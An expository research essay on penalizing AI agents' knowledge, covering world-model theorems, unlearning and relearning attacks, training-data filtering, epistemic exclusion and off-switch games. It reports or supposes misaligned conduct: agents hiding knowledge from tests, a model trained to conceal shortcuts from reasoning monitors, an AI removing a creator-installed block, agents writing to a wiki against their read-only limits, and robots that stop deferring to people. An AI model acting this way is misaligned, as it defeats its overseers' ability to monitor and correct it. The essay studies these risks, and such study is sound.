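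A designer can test how much an agent has learned about one environment by swapping it into another at the last moment and comparing its performance with that of an agent that was in the second environment all along. The larger the shortfall, the more the agent had learned about the first environment. A go-kart that uses a camera to prepare for a right turn will do badly if the turn suddenly becomes a left one, while a go-kart that drives straight until it bumps into a wall will do equally well either way. Giving the second go-kart a recorder that stores everything its sensors detect doesn't change its result, so the test avoids the main fault of mutual information, under which raw recordings score at least as highly as understanding.

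The venture gives the test some numbers. Suppose the state changes just after the agent sees a signal about it:

- With a perfect signal, the agent either enters a bad venture and loses 10, or misses a good one that would have paid 10. The shortfall is 10 in both cases.
- With the consultant who is right 80% of the time, the shortfall is 6. If a good state turns bad after the report, the agent enters 80% of the time and loses 8 on average. If the state had been bad from the start, it would have entered 20% of the time and lost 2.
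- With the consultant who is right only 60% of the time, the shortfall is zero, because at a prior of 0.3 the agent stays out whatever the report.

Flint rejects the action-based definition of knowledge, using the example of a ship that maps a coastline and then sinks. Nobody ever acts on the map, so by that definition there was no knowledge aboard, yet a visitor to the ship could have seen an accurate map taking shape. Similarly, if a robot vacuum has built a model of its owners, a test of its actions would detect the model only once the vacuum had used it.

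In a reply to Flint, Charlie Steiner suggested that people count the map as knowledge because they expect someone could read it. A physical definition would then need a model of who might read what. Wentworth instead described an agent that chooses an action for every possible state of the world, but must choose the same action in any two states it can't tell apart. An agent that acts differently in two states must therefore be able to distinguish them, but one that acts the same in both may be unable to distinguish them or may have no reason yet to treat them differently.

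### How competence reveals a model of the world

If an agent can reach enough different goals, its behaviour does establish a minimum level of knowledge. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that someone who can observe how such an agent pursues various goals can reconstruct the probabilities that govern its environment. They assume the following:

- The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent can get from any state to any other, and the probability that an action in one state leads to another state never changes.
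- The agent always sees the current state and doesn't choose its actions at random.
- A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. The number of sub-goals in the longest sequence is the goal's depth, n.
- For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The number δ (delta) is its maximum failure rate.

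The reconstruction works by offering the agent choices between two goals. Suppose that whenever the vacuum beeps at a closed door, one of its owners opens the door with probability 0.7. The designer tells the vacuum to beep ten times and achieve either of two goals: the door opens at most r times, or it opens more than r times. Each goal requires a different first move, so the first move shows which goal the vacuum has chosen.

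| r | Chance of at most r openings | Chance of more than r openings | Better goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | More than r |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | More than r |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | At most r |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | At most r |

A vacuum that chooses well switches goals between r = 6 and r = 7. From the switch alone, the designer can infer that the vacuum acts as if the probability were between about 0.64 and 0.74. More beeps would narrow the range. An imperfect agent might switch a little early or late, which makes the estimate less precise. Repeating this for every combination of state, action and result gives a complete model of the environment without access to the agent's internal workings.

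If the true probability is p, Richens and colleagues prove that the error of the estimate is at most

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For the door, where p is 0.7, the limits are:

| Goal depth | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.205 | 0.290 | 0.648 |
| 101 | 0.065 | 0.092 | 0.205 |
| 10,001 | 0.006 | 0.009 | 0.020 |

Even an agent with only a tenth of the best possible success rate must have an accurate model if it keeps up that rate on long enough goals.

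This sets a minimum for measured knowledge. Suppose every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely at first. An agent with δ = 0 at depth 101 determines p to within 0.071, whatever p is, so its behaviour carries at least −ln(2 × 0.0707) = 1.96 nats of information about p. For a hundred unrelated probabilities, the minimum is 196 nats, and increasing the depth a hundredfold adds 2.3 nats per probability. So past some level of general competence, an agent's knowledge of its environment can't be low. If the penalty is λ per nat, the agent must either accept a penalty of at least 1.96λ for each such probability or become less competent.

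### What a competent agent can still be ignorant of

The theorem allows some ignorance. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action does not need a model. It has to know which action is most likely to produce the result, but not how likely any result is. They also point out that an agent can be badly wrong about rare events. If p is 0.001 and δ is zero, the error limit at depth 101 is still 0.0045, more than four times p.

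The assumption of competence at every goal is also demanding. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that an imperfect agent whose moves depend only on its goal and the current state can't satisfy it at every depth, because for any failure rate below 1, the agent does worse on some long goal. The paper replaces the assumption with one about a single transition, meaning a particular action in a particular state leading to a particular result. If an agent does well on goals that depend only on that transition, its behaviour determines the transition's probability. For example, if its success rate on such goals up to depth 100 is at least 95% of the best possible, its behaviour determines a probability of 0.7 to within about 0.017. The agent could still have a completely wrong model of other parts of its environment.

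A designer could build a transit network planner that lays out tracks competently without a model of its inspectors' tastes, as long as none of its goals depends on them. But knowledge that an agent acquires for some goals can serve others. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Richens, 2026) proves that agents which learn to estimate future rewards on a rich enough set of reward functions also contain a unique and accurate model of their environment. In one experiment, an agent controlling a simulated robot arm trained only on reaching positions. A new policy, trained entirely inside the model recovered from that agent, performed almost optimally on goals about velocity.

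Acting at random doesn't let an agent avoid having a model. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomize and agents that see only part of their environment, provided that δ is below one half. In the second extension, goals refer to the real state of the environment, so an agent can achieve one without realizing it. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an agent could be perfectly competent without knowing the underlying probabilities, as in the extreme case of an agent that observes nothing.

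The experiments suggest that the procedure can work even when the theorem guarantees nothing about its accuracy. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not limit the error. A simplified version of the procedure still recovered the environment's probabilities with a low average error, and the error fell as the agents became capable of longer goals.

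However, the procedure measures only the knowledge that an agent's choices reflect. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that it can underestimate what an agent knows if the agent has a good model but plans badly. It would also underestimate an agent that chose badly on purpose. If the vacuum lost points whenever the designer recovered an accurate probability for the door, it could switch goals at r = 3 during the test and keep using the true probability at home.

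### What language models keep after unlearning

An agent needs a model of how its environment works to be generally competent, but it doesn't need most isolated facts, such as the year of a particular treaty. A developer who hasn't filtered a subject out of the training data can try to remove the model's knowledge of it later through unlearning, which is further training meant to erase particular knowledge and keep the rest. Researchers usually judge the result by the model's answers, so unlearning is a practical test of how well accuracy measures knowledge.

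Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal using mutual information. A method has removed the founding year of the World Health Organization if the model's weights would have been the same had the year been 1949 instead of 1948. To test for this, they briefly retrained models on some of the facts that the methods were meant to remove, then asked about others that could not be guessed from the first set. For facts that the models had learned in their original training, accuracy returned to at least 88% of what it would have been without unlearning, so most of the information was still in the weights.

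They also made a model hide invented birthdays, to check that retraining could expose hidden knowledge. The first row of the table shows the result. A model that had never learned the birthdays scored at most 31.2% after the same retraining, so retraining couldn't have taught the first model the answers. The other rows come from *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which tested an 8-billion-parameter model on the dates of twentieth-century events.

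| Facts and method | Accuracy before unlearning | After unlearning | After light retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented birthdays, deliberately hidden (Deeb and Roger) | 98% | 35% | 83% |
| Historical dates, standard method (Xiao and colleagues) | 68.4% | 33.0% | 64.3% |
| Historical dates, newer method (Xiao and colleagues) | 68.4% | 25.9% | 30.9% |

The standard unlearning method, RMU, pushes the model's internal activity toward a random pattern whenever the unwanted subject comes up. Xiao and colleagues found that unlearning methods mostly alter the few directions in which that activity varies most, and that retraining easily reverses those changes. Their method mainly alters the other directions. The model's general knowledge score fell from 65.1% to 63.8% with their method and to 56.8% with RMU.

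Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) made similar progress in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*. They erased 18 subjects, including Harry Potter and the Second World War, from two models. They argue that earlier methods overlook the embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent each word or part of a word. On the larger model, light retraining brought accuracy back to between 70% and 76% after erasure with earlier methods. With a method that also edited the embeddings, accuracy was 29% after erasure and 35% after retraining, where guessing would give 25%.

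These results are encouraging, but they don't prove that the knowledge is gone. Deeb and Roger warn that retraining might fail to expose facts that are hidden separately, each in a different part of the model's weights. Retraining is a stricter test than asking questions, but it still gives only a lower bound on what the model knows.

The usual tests can miss knowledge even without any retraining. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) reports that knowledge that seems absent when a model answers single questions can re-emerge over a longer conversation, although models treated with RMU changed little. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) compared twelve methods on four models and found that methods that produce similar forgetting in behaviour can change the inside of the model very differently. They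 measured how sensitive a model's predictions are to each of its parameters. On one model, three methods changed this sensitivity by less than 0.1% for the subject they were meant to remove. RMU changed it by 7.1%, but also by 6.0% for related material that the model was supposed to keep. They note that even a large change doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone.

A model's internal activity can reveal knowledge that is missing from its answers. In *Measure, Don't Optimize*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined 398 public models that had supposedly unlearned facts about fictitious authors. For questions the models no longer answered, they checked whether the missing names were still among the ten words that the models' internal activity most strongly suggested. In 85% of the models, the names appeared more often than in a model that had never learned the facts. The results varied across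 the eight unlearning methods, and with one of them the typical model was no different from one that had never learned the facts. Models that scored higher on this test also recovered the knowledge faster when retrained, although the scores couldn't predict which facts would return.

Song and colleagues then trained models to lower this score directly, which amounts to a knowledge penalty. The scores fell, but retraining recovered more of the knowledge than it had before, because the training had hidden the knowledge from the measurement instead of removing it. Song and colleagues conclude that developers should use such scores as an independent check and shouldn't train against them without first testing what happens. On that advice, a designer can use the score to check whether a separate knowledge penalty has worked.

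## Knowledge in disguised form or outside the agent

A system can act on a fact without holding any belief that an observer would recognize as being about that fact. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Epistemic exclusion*, describes this problem for an AI that doesn't model some part of reality and doesn't want to, or that models it only crudely, with limited accuracy. Such an exclusion could prevent an AI from understanding its programmers well enough to manipulate them. Yudkowsky wrote that nobody had yet investigated how to build an exclusion that the AI would maintain.

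### The basement and the number 333

Yudkowsky gives an example of an AI that predicts everything else in the world very well but doesn't know what is in its owner's basement. Its designer can keep it out of the basement, but the basement's contents affect the rest of the house. A freezer, for instance, raises the electricity bill and changes what the owner buys.

Suppose the chance of a freezer is 0.5, and there are ten possible signs of it elsewhere, such as a high bill or a bulk order of meat. Each sign appears 90% of the time if there is a freezer and 10% of the time if there isn't, and nothing else connects the signs. An AI that sees a high bill should expect a bulk order with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, up from 0.5. It could store this as a fact about bills and orders that doesn't mention the basement.

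But storing the chance of every combination of ten signs takes 1,023 numbers. If the AI assumes that one hidden yes-or-no quantity affects all the signs, it needs only 21: the chance that the quantity is "yes", and the chance of each sign in either case. Training for accuracy with limited memory and data therefore favours the hidden quantity. The AI might have no name for this quantity and never connect it with a basement, but the quantity functions as a belief about the freezer. After four signs have appeared, the odds that it is "yes" are 6,561 to 1.

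Yudkowsky's other example is a good mathematician who never knows whether 333 is prime. 333 is not prime, because it equals 3 × 111. An old check called casting out nines shows this quickly. A number and the sum of its digits leave the same remainder when divided by 9, and 3 + 3 + 3 = 9, so 9 divides 333. The mathematician would have to avoid this check whenever 333 came up. Yudkowsky also asks what would happen if someone told it to multiply 3 by 100 + 10 + 1.

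A penalty on mutual information wouldn't apply to the discovery that 333 is composite, because this is true in every possible state of the world and an ideal reasoner has no uncertainty about it. A measure of what a limited reasoner can work out would count the discovery, but the designer would still have to discourage the ordinary arithmetic that leads to it.

Yudkowsky adds that an imperfect exclusion may be good enough in practice, since a designer seldom needs an AI that knows nothing about one subject and predicts everything else as well as possible. If it is acceptable for the AI to be 90% sure about the freezer, the designer can let it see one of the ten signs. A second sign pointing the same way would make it 98.8% sure.

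### Would the AI keep the exclusion?

A later post, *For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation*, argues that keeping an AI from thinking about a topic can be harder than solving the problem this is meant to avoid. The post discusses a proposal to stop an early superintelligent AI from thinking about superintelligences elsewhere in the universe, for fear that they could exploit the AI through its own reasoning about them, even if it never received a message from them.

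In the post's scenario, the AI reads a science fiction story about a bandit who may be signalling from outside Earth, and notices that it can't think properly about distant superintelligences. Its creators most likely blocked these thoughts to protect it, but a distant superintelligence posing as its creators might have installed the block. The AI cares about the real humans, so it removes the block to find out who installed it. Instead of blocking thoughts, the post recommends making the AI's own defences against such influence trustworthy, though its author has no idea how to do that. The author also acknowledges relying on a single scenario, to which there are many valid objections.

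The scenario requires a subject that the AI has strong reasons to think about and a block that it can notice. An AI would have less reason to be suspicious about a basement. A knowledge penalty also differs from a block if the AI values a low penalty, because then the AI has no reason to remove the penalty. But training might not give the AI that value, as with Salib's machine that came to value bending metal. The AI would then treat the penalty as an obstacle, like the block.

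### Three routes around a penalty

Even an AI that leaves a penalty in place can get the benefits of knowledge without being penalized. It can rebuild the knowledge from facts that the designer considers harmless, acquire habits that work as well as beliefs, or rely on information stored outside itself.

| Where the knowledge is | Action penalty | Belief penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt from related facts | Doesn't apply if the designer hasn't classed the sources as inquiry | Applies only if the measure includes what the agent can infer |
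| In habits of action | Doesn't apply if the agent learns by doing its job | Doesn't apply if the measure looks for explicit beliefs |
| In notes, tools or other agents | Applies to lookups, but not to handing over the whole decision | Doesn't apply while the information stays outside whatever the designer measures |

### Facts that no document states

Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether language models could infer facts that their training documents only implied. They gave five well-known cities meaningless names, such as "City 50337" for Paris, and trained GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 statements per city, giving its distance and direction from places at least 2,000 kilometres away. Several statements together identify a city, because one distance places it on a circle, a second usually narrows it to two points, and a third decides between them. No single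 statement does, so a designer who wanted to delete every document saying that City 50337 is Paris would not have found any.

After training, the models could often name the city, its country and a common local food, although they had never trained on such questions. In other tasks, models trained only on individual coin flips could state whether the coin was biased. When the researchers instead put up to 200 of the city statements into the prompt and didn't let the model reason in writing, the model essentially failed. This suggests that the models inferred the cities during training, not while answering.

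The models' performance was unreliable, particularly on complicated facts. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where the researchers compared them, but both models are now old. The test was also easier than recovering a fact that a designer had removed from a whole training corpus, because the models had already learned about Paris and only had to match it with a new name.

An action penalty on reading about Paris wouldn't apply to reading distances from an unnamed city. A belief penalty might apply if the designer tested what the model could infer instead of searching its memory for statements about Paris. Garcia's oblivious agents could infer their hidden objective in the same way.

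### Filtering the training data

The main practical attempt at epistemic exclusion is to filter training data. O'Brien and colleagues did this to make models ignorant of biology that could help someone build a weapon. They began with a list of suspicious terms drawn from scientific papers. Their stricter filter removed every document containing at least two of the terms, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training. A gentler version used a small language model to check the flagged documents in the final stage, and removed about 5% of the documents. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train a model.

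They had trouble testing for ignorance. Always picking the longest answer would score 46% on their multiple-choice benchmark, so they set aside questions that other models could answer from the options alone. On a version of the test that scored each answer separately, the filtered models did no better than chance.

They compared filtering with circuit-breaking, a form of later training that scrambles a model's internal activity when an unwanted subject comes up. Further training on ordinary encyclopedia articles soon undid the circuit-breaking, but the filtered models still lacked knowledge of the subject. This difference fits the finding that unlearning often leaves information in a model's weights.

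O'Brien and colleagues tested what happens when a model gets the missing text back, using 1,000 questions they wrote, each easy to answer with the abstract of a particular paper. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. Models with circuit-breaking still resisted answering, but none of the defences worked when retraining was combined with the abstract. They note that someone who can search for dangerous information hardly needs a model to find it. That is less reassuring for a designer who worries about what an agent will do with the information.

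Filters also miss some material. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recall that the early language model GPT-2 picked up basic French from scraps quoted in English documents. They therefore removed individual words and word fragments instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the computing. When they filtered whole documents, the equivalent figure was about a thirtieth. After being trained to answer multiple-choice questions, the models filtered by word scored around chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss in other subjects.

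Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew. Treutlein and colleagues' results suggest the opposite trend, since the more capable model was better at inferring what its data only implied. The largest model in the filtering experiments was small by current standards, so those experiments don't show which effect is stronger in the most capable models.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) identifies labelling as the critical difficulty in data filtering, because a filter needs accurate labels for a huge number of documents. It describes an alternative in which developers steer the unwanted knowledge into chosen parts of the network during training and then remove those parts. In one experiment, this worked even when the labels covered only half of the harmful samples, a case in which filtering fails.

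Researchers disagree about how hard it is to restore what a filter removes. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) rescaled some of the weights in O'Brien and colleagues' models without changing any answer, then retrained the models. The table gives each model's accuracy after the same short retraining.

| Model | Accuracy on the questions used for retraining | Accuracy on other questions |
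|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, with rescaled weights | 69.3% | 54.0% |

Rescaling the unfiltered model's weights in a different way made it learn more slowly than the ordinary filtered model. Rosati and colleagues conclude that the apparent resistance came from how the weights represented the model. Their retraining was much shorter than O'Brien and colleagues', and the filtered model still trailed slightly on the other questions. The experiment therefore shows that slow relearning is poor evidence of ignorance, but it doesn't show that the filtered model knew the material before retraining.

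Rosati and colleagues also point out that if a developer leaves out a set of documents and nothing else in training depends on them, the mutual information between those documents and the finished model is exactly zero. The model could still know a good deal about their subject, because it can learn the same things from other documents. A penalty on information about the excluded documents would therefore be zero, however much the model knew about their subject.

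A small amount of text can be enough to undo a filter. In *DETER* (2026), the largest filtered model could predict medical text as well as an unfiltered one after retraining on about 100,000 tokens, or word fragments, of medical papers. When the researchers also trained the model against medical text from the start, it needed 2.09 million tokens, still only 0.01% of its original training text. These figures aren't directly comparable with the results of O'Brien and colleagues, who tested specialized facts rather than medical text in general. But an agent that can read at length and learn from what it reads might soon acquire the knowledge that was filtered out.

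Filtering also doesn't seem to work on everything a designer might want to exclude. O'Brien and colleagues suspect it works for precise facts found in few documents, but not for tendencies such as producing toxic text. A model can learn a tendency from many sources and doesn't need exact knowledge to act on it.

### Habits that do the work of beliefs

Suppose an agent faces thousands of ventures, each with a lamp that, like the consultant's report, matches the true state 80% of the time. The agent tries different responses to the lamp, keeps whichever pays best, and ends up entering when the lamp is green and staying out otherwise. It never assigns a probability to anything, yet its rule is worth 1 per venture on average, as much as the consultant's report is worth to an agent that updates by Bayes' rule.

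At λ = 8, a belief penalty would make the Bayesian agent avoid the report, but it wouldn't affect the agent with the habit if the designer measured only explicit probabilities. An action penalty wouldn't help if the designer classed entering ventures as work. Flint's test of swapping the environment at the last moment would reveal the habit if the designer thought to test the lamp, because the agent acts just as it would if it believed the lamp's signal.

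Habits are less flexible than beliefs. If the payoff for a good venture fell from 10 to 4, a Bayesian agent would see that a favourable report no longer justified entering. The agent with the habit would keep entering on green and lose an average of 1.16 each time until it learned a new habit.

A habit can cause the same problem as a belief. A transit planner might learn by trial and error to draw maps in a style that inspectors approve, without ever modelling the inspectors. Their approval would still be weaker evidence that the network was good, which was Kumar and Garrabrant's concern.

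A model can also turn a habit into something it can state. Treutlein and colleagues trained some models only to give the output of an unnamed function for each input. These models could then often write a definition of the function and compute its inverse, although they failed on certain functions. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites another study in which language models could describe behaviour they had learned in training. A designer therefore can't assume that knowledge learned as a habit will stay in that form.

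### Penalizing what a model writes

Many language models reason in writing before they answer, so a designer might penalize any mention of the protected subject in that reasoning. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Google, 2026), the safety report accompanying the model's introduction in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), describes an accident that shows what such a penalty can do. During a small training run that wasn't part of any production model, Google mistakenly applied a penalty for shortcuts, which are ways of getting a high score without doing the task as intended, to a model's written reasoning.

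Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. By the end of the run, the model used words related to shortcuts 61% less often, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions were 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If shortcuts increased in proportion to their signs, the model took 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number it didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the omissions.

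OpenAI had described a similar effect a year earlier in *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), which reported that penalizing a model's "bad thoughts" didn't stop most of its misbehaviour and taught it to hide its intentions. OpenAI advised developers not to put strong pressure on written reasoning. Google now avoids training its models against the monitors that read their reasoning, according to a passage quoted in *Gemini 4 Argon: The Model and Safety Cards*, a review of Google's documents.

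These results concern what models express, not what they know. Google's penalty reduced the words it targeted, but Google didn't measure whether the model knew any less about shortcuts. A penalty on writing could limit a model's thinking if the model needed to write to solve a problem. The same review reports that Argon can often evade monitoring of its reasoning when it has a motive to, but does worse on hard tasks when it does. On easier tasks, a designer would have little reason to conclude that the model was ignorant of a subject because it didn't mention it.

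### Where does the agent end?

In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers ask where a mind stops. Their example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he needs to remember. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up its address in his notebook, while another visitor, Inga, remembers it. Most people would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed it too, because his notebook plays the same part in his life as her memory does in hers. He always has it with him, can consult it easily and trusts what is written in it. They are less sure whether he must also have accepted the information at some earlier time.

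By these standards, an AI agent's knowledge includes a file that it loads at the start of every task and relies on without checking, but not a web page that it has never visited. Another agent that it sometimes consults is harder to classify, though Clark and Chalmers allow that one person's beliefs could depend partly on another person's mind. Critics, including Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa, reply that a close connection between a person and a tool doesn't make the tool part of the person's mind.

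A designer doesn't have to settle that dispute, but does have to decide what the penalty covers. If it covers only the agent's internal memory, the agent can keep a perfect report about the venture in a file and read it just before deciding. An hourly penalty would then start when the agent read the report, not when it acquired it. If the penalty covers everything the agent could look up, an agent with a web browser already has the maximum penalty for every public fact, so the penalty doesn't discourage it from looking one up.

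A better boundary might include any store the agent regularly uses to make decisions, whether or not a philosopher would call it part of the agent's mind. The designer could also penalize each lookup, as Strauss and colleagues proposed for a robot's memories.

Penalizing lookups doesn't cover delegation. Suppose the agent lets a helper with the same goals decide about the venture, and the helper has seen a perfect signal. The agent still gives the good state a probability of 0.3, so its measured knowledge hasn't changed, but its expected utility has risen by 3. To prevent this, the designer would have to apply the penalty to the agent and the helper together.

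That may be difficult if the designer doesn't know which agents are cooperating. Jack Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, reports that researchers found about 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki by AI agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents were supposed to read the internet without writing to it, but they used the wiki to ask one another for answers and pool their results. OpenAI later acknowledged the incident. A penalty based on one agent's memory would have counted another agent's posted answer only after the first agent read it.

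## What a knowledge penalty does to asking, deferring and the agent's surroundings

A knowledge penalty that an agent can't evade may still do harm, because some safe behaviour depends on the value of information. An agent may ask a person before acting because the answer could improve its decision, and penalizing what it learns makes asking less worthwhile. The penalty can also give the agent a reason to change its surroundings so that there is less to learn about them.

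### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that aims to do what a person wants but is unsure what that is. The robot can take a particular action, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the robot can enter the venture on the person's behalf, and the good state is the one in which she wants it. The robot's prior for the good state is 0.7. Acting unasked is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4. If the robot waits, the person allows the venture only if she wants it, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7. The robot gains 3 by deferring.

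If U is what the act is worth to the person, the gain from deferring is

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

This is "decide after" minus "decide now" from the proof of Good's theorem, with the person's answer as the signal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out the analogy. They prove that a robot never expects to lose by deferring to a rational person, and that it expects to gain if it thinks the act might be either good or bad for her. The robot benefits only because her answer depends on what she wants, so it would gain nothing by letting a random event switch it off.

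The gain from deferring shrinks if the person makes mistakes. If her answer is right 80% of the time, deferring is worth 5, and at 70% it is worth no more than acting without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

Now add a belief penalty with λ = 5. The answer of someone who is always right reveals the state, which carries 0.611 nats.

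| Robot's choice | Expected utility | Added penalty | Total | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act unasked | 4 | 0 | 4 | 30% |
| Ask a person who is always right | 7 | 3.05 | 3.95 | 0% |
| Ask a person who is right 80% of the time | 5 | 0.82 | 4.18 | 6% |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

If the person is always right, the robot acts without asking her and does harm 30% of the time. It would still ask the less reliable person, because her answer has a higher break-even weight.

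These figures assume that the robot won't find out how the venture went. If it will find out, and the penalty covers that knowledge too, acting without asking also adds 3.05 to the penalty, so the penalty no longer discourages asking. The danger is therefore greatest for harm that the robot would never learn about.

### When asking has a cost

Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, examine the off-switch game when people need time to consider a proposal. In that case, the best robot sometimes acts without asking. They think this is partly desirable, since a robot that asked before picking up every mug would be practically useless.

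A knowledge penalty discourages asking in a more dangerous way, because as λ rises it first stops robots that are fairly sure of themselves from asking. Of these, a robot that is fairly sure its act is good will go ahead without asking. At λ = 5, a robot with a prior of 0.5 still asks, because it gains 5 and the penalty is 3.47. A robot with a prior of 0.9 doesn't ask, because it would gain 1 and the penalty would be 1.63.

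*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) adds a loss from asking to a case in which the robot knows something its operator doesn't. A warehouse robot is about to pull an item from a high shelf, and its sensors show that the stack will probably fall. It thinks there is an even chance that its operator has preferences on which pulling the item would mean an average loss of 840 for her. Otherwise, she wouldn't want to stop it. Asking causes a loss of 100. If the operator understood that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, asking would prevent an average loss of 420, for a net gain of 320. A penalty of more than 320 for what her answer reveals about her preferences would outweigh that gain.

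In Tong's example, the robot doesn't ask even without such a penalty. The operator thinks a hazard is only 30% likely, which makes the retrieval worth 49 to her on average, and she doesn't treat a question from the robot as a warning. She would approve if asked, so the robot has no reason to ask and goes ahead with the dangerous retrieval.

### Exempting what people want

A designer could try to restore asking by exempting information about human wishes from the penalty. The robot with a prior of 0.7 would then ask again, because it would gain 3 without a penalty. But people's answers often depend on facts as well as wishes. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that has code for deleting a person's files. Only she knows whether her operating system is the old version or the new one, and only the assistant knows which version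 the code suits. The two versions are equally likely, and so are the two kinds of code.

| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | +3 | −5 |
| New version | −1 | +5 |

The assistant does best by running old code at once and asking before it runs new code, which the person approves only if she has the new version. This plan averages 1.75, compared with 1 if the assistant always asks. So an assistant with private information may do better by not always deferring, even to a perfectly rational person.

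When the assistant asks, it learns which version she has. That is a fact about her computer, so an exemption for learning her wishes wouldn't cover it. Asking about new code is worth 2.5, but at λ = 5 the answer adds 3.47 to the penalty, so the assistant stops asking and the average payoff falls to 0.5.

The exemption would also cover much more than answers. By Good's theorem, the agent would have a reason to learn about people's wishes from any free source, including their diaries and cameras in their homes. Kumar and Garrabrant wanted to prevent their transit planner from studying its inspectors' tastes, but the exemption would let it do so without penalty.

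An agent that learned enough this way might also stop asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that if a robot has other sources of information about what a person wants, it might disable its off switch, consult those sources and then decide for itself. In the venture, a favourable report from a free source that is right 80% of the time would raise the robot's probability from 0.7 to 0.90. Asking would then be worth only 0.97, so even a small cost would deter the robot from asking. This would matter less if the robot's beliefs were always accurate. In a comment on Freedman and Gleave's post, one of the pair imagines an AI convinced that someone loves vanilla ice cream. When the person asks for chocolate, the AI concludes that they can't admit to their plain tastes.

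An agent can also learn what people want by experimenting on them. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) shows that when a person chooses only for immediate reward, an assistant may have an incentive to interfere with what she sees, because her reaction reveals her preferences. The incentive disappears if she can tell the assistant her preferences directly.

That suggests a narrower exemption, covering only what people deliberately tell the agent in reply to a proposal. It would include the answer about the operating system but not the diaries. An agent could still make proposals just to learn from the replies, and twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish a million possibilities, so the designer would need to limit the number of proposals or review them.

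*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives deference its own utility function instead of basing it on the value of information. It ranks this function above the others, so no gain on the task can outweigh deference. If a designer also ranked the knowledge penalty below deference, no value of λ would stop the robot from asking. The designer would still have to keep the robot from asking about every mug.

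### Knowing less can mean deferring less

Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant can always defer without loss if the person knows everything it knows. But knowing less can also make an assistant defer less, as in their example of an assistant that offers to fix the bugs in a programmer's code and sometimes adds new ones. Only the programmer knows whether she is a novice or an expert, and only the assistant can see how many bugs there are. A novice always benefits from its help, but an expert benefits only if there are many bugs.

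| What the assistant can see | When it asks | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Whether there are few, some or many bugs | If there are few or some | 1.83 |
| Only whether there are few | If there are few | 1.67 |
| Nothing | Always | 1.50 |

The last row follows from the same payoffs. An assistant that can't distinguish "some" from "many" fixes the bugs in both cases without asking, because an expert gains more from the help when there are many bugs than she loses when there are some.

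Suppose the assistant can see for free whether there are few bugs, and the penalty applies to anything more it learns about their number. Distinguishing "some" from "many" adds 0.17 to the average payoff and provides 0.46 nats of information, so with a penalty weight above 0.36 the assistant chooses not to learn which it is. It then asks in a third of cases instead of two thirds. If it were kept from learning anything about the bugs, it would always ask, so partial ignorance is the worst case here.

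### Making the world easier to predict

Mutual information can't exceed the entropy of what the agent is learning about, so an agent penalized for mutual information can lower its penalty by making the world more predictable before observing it.

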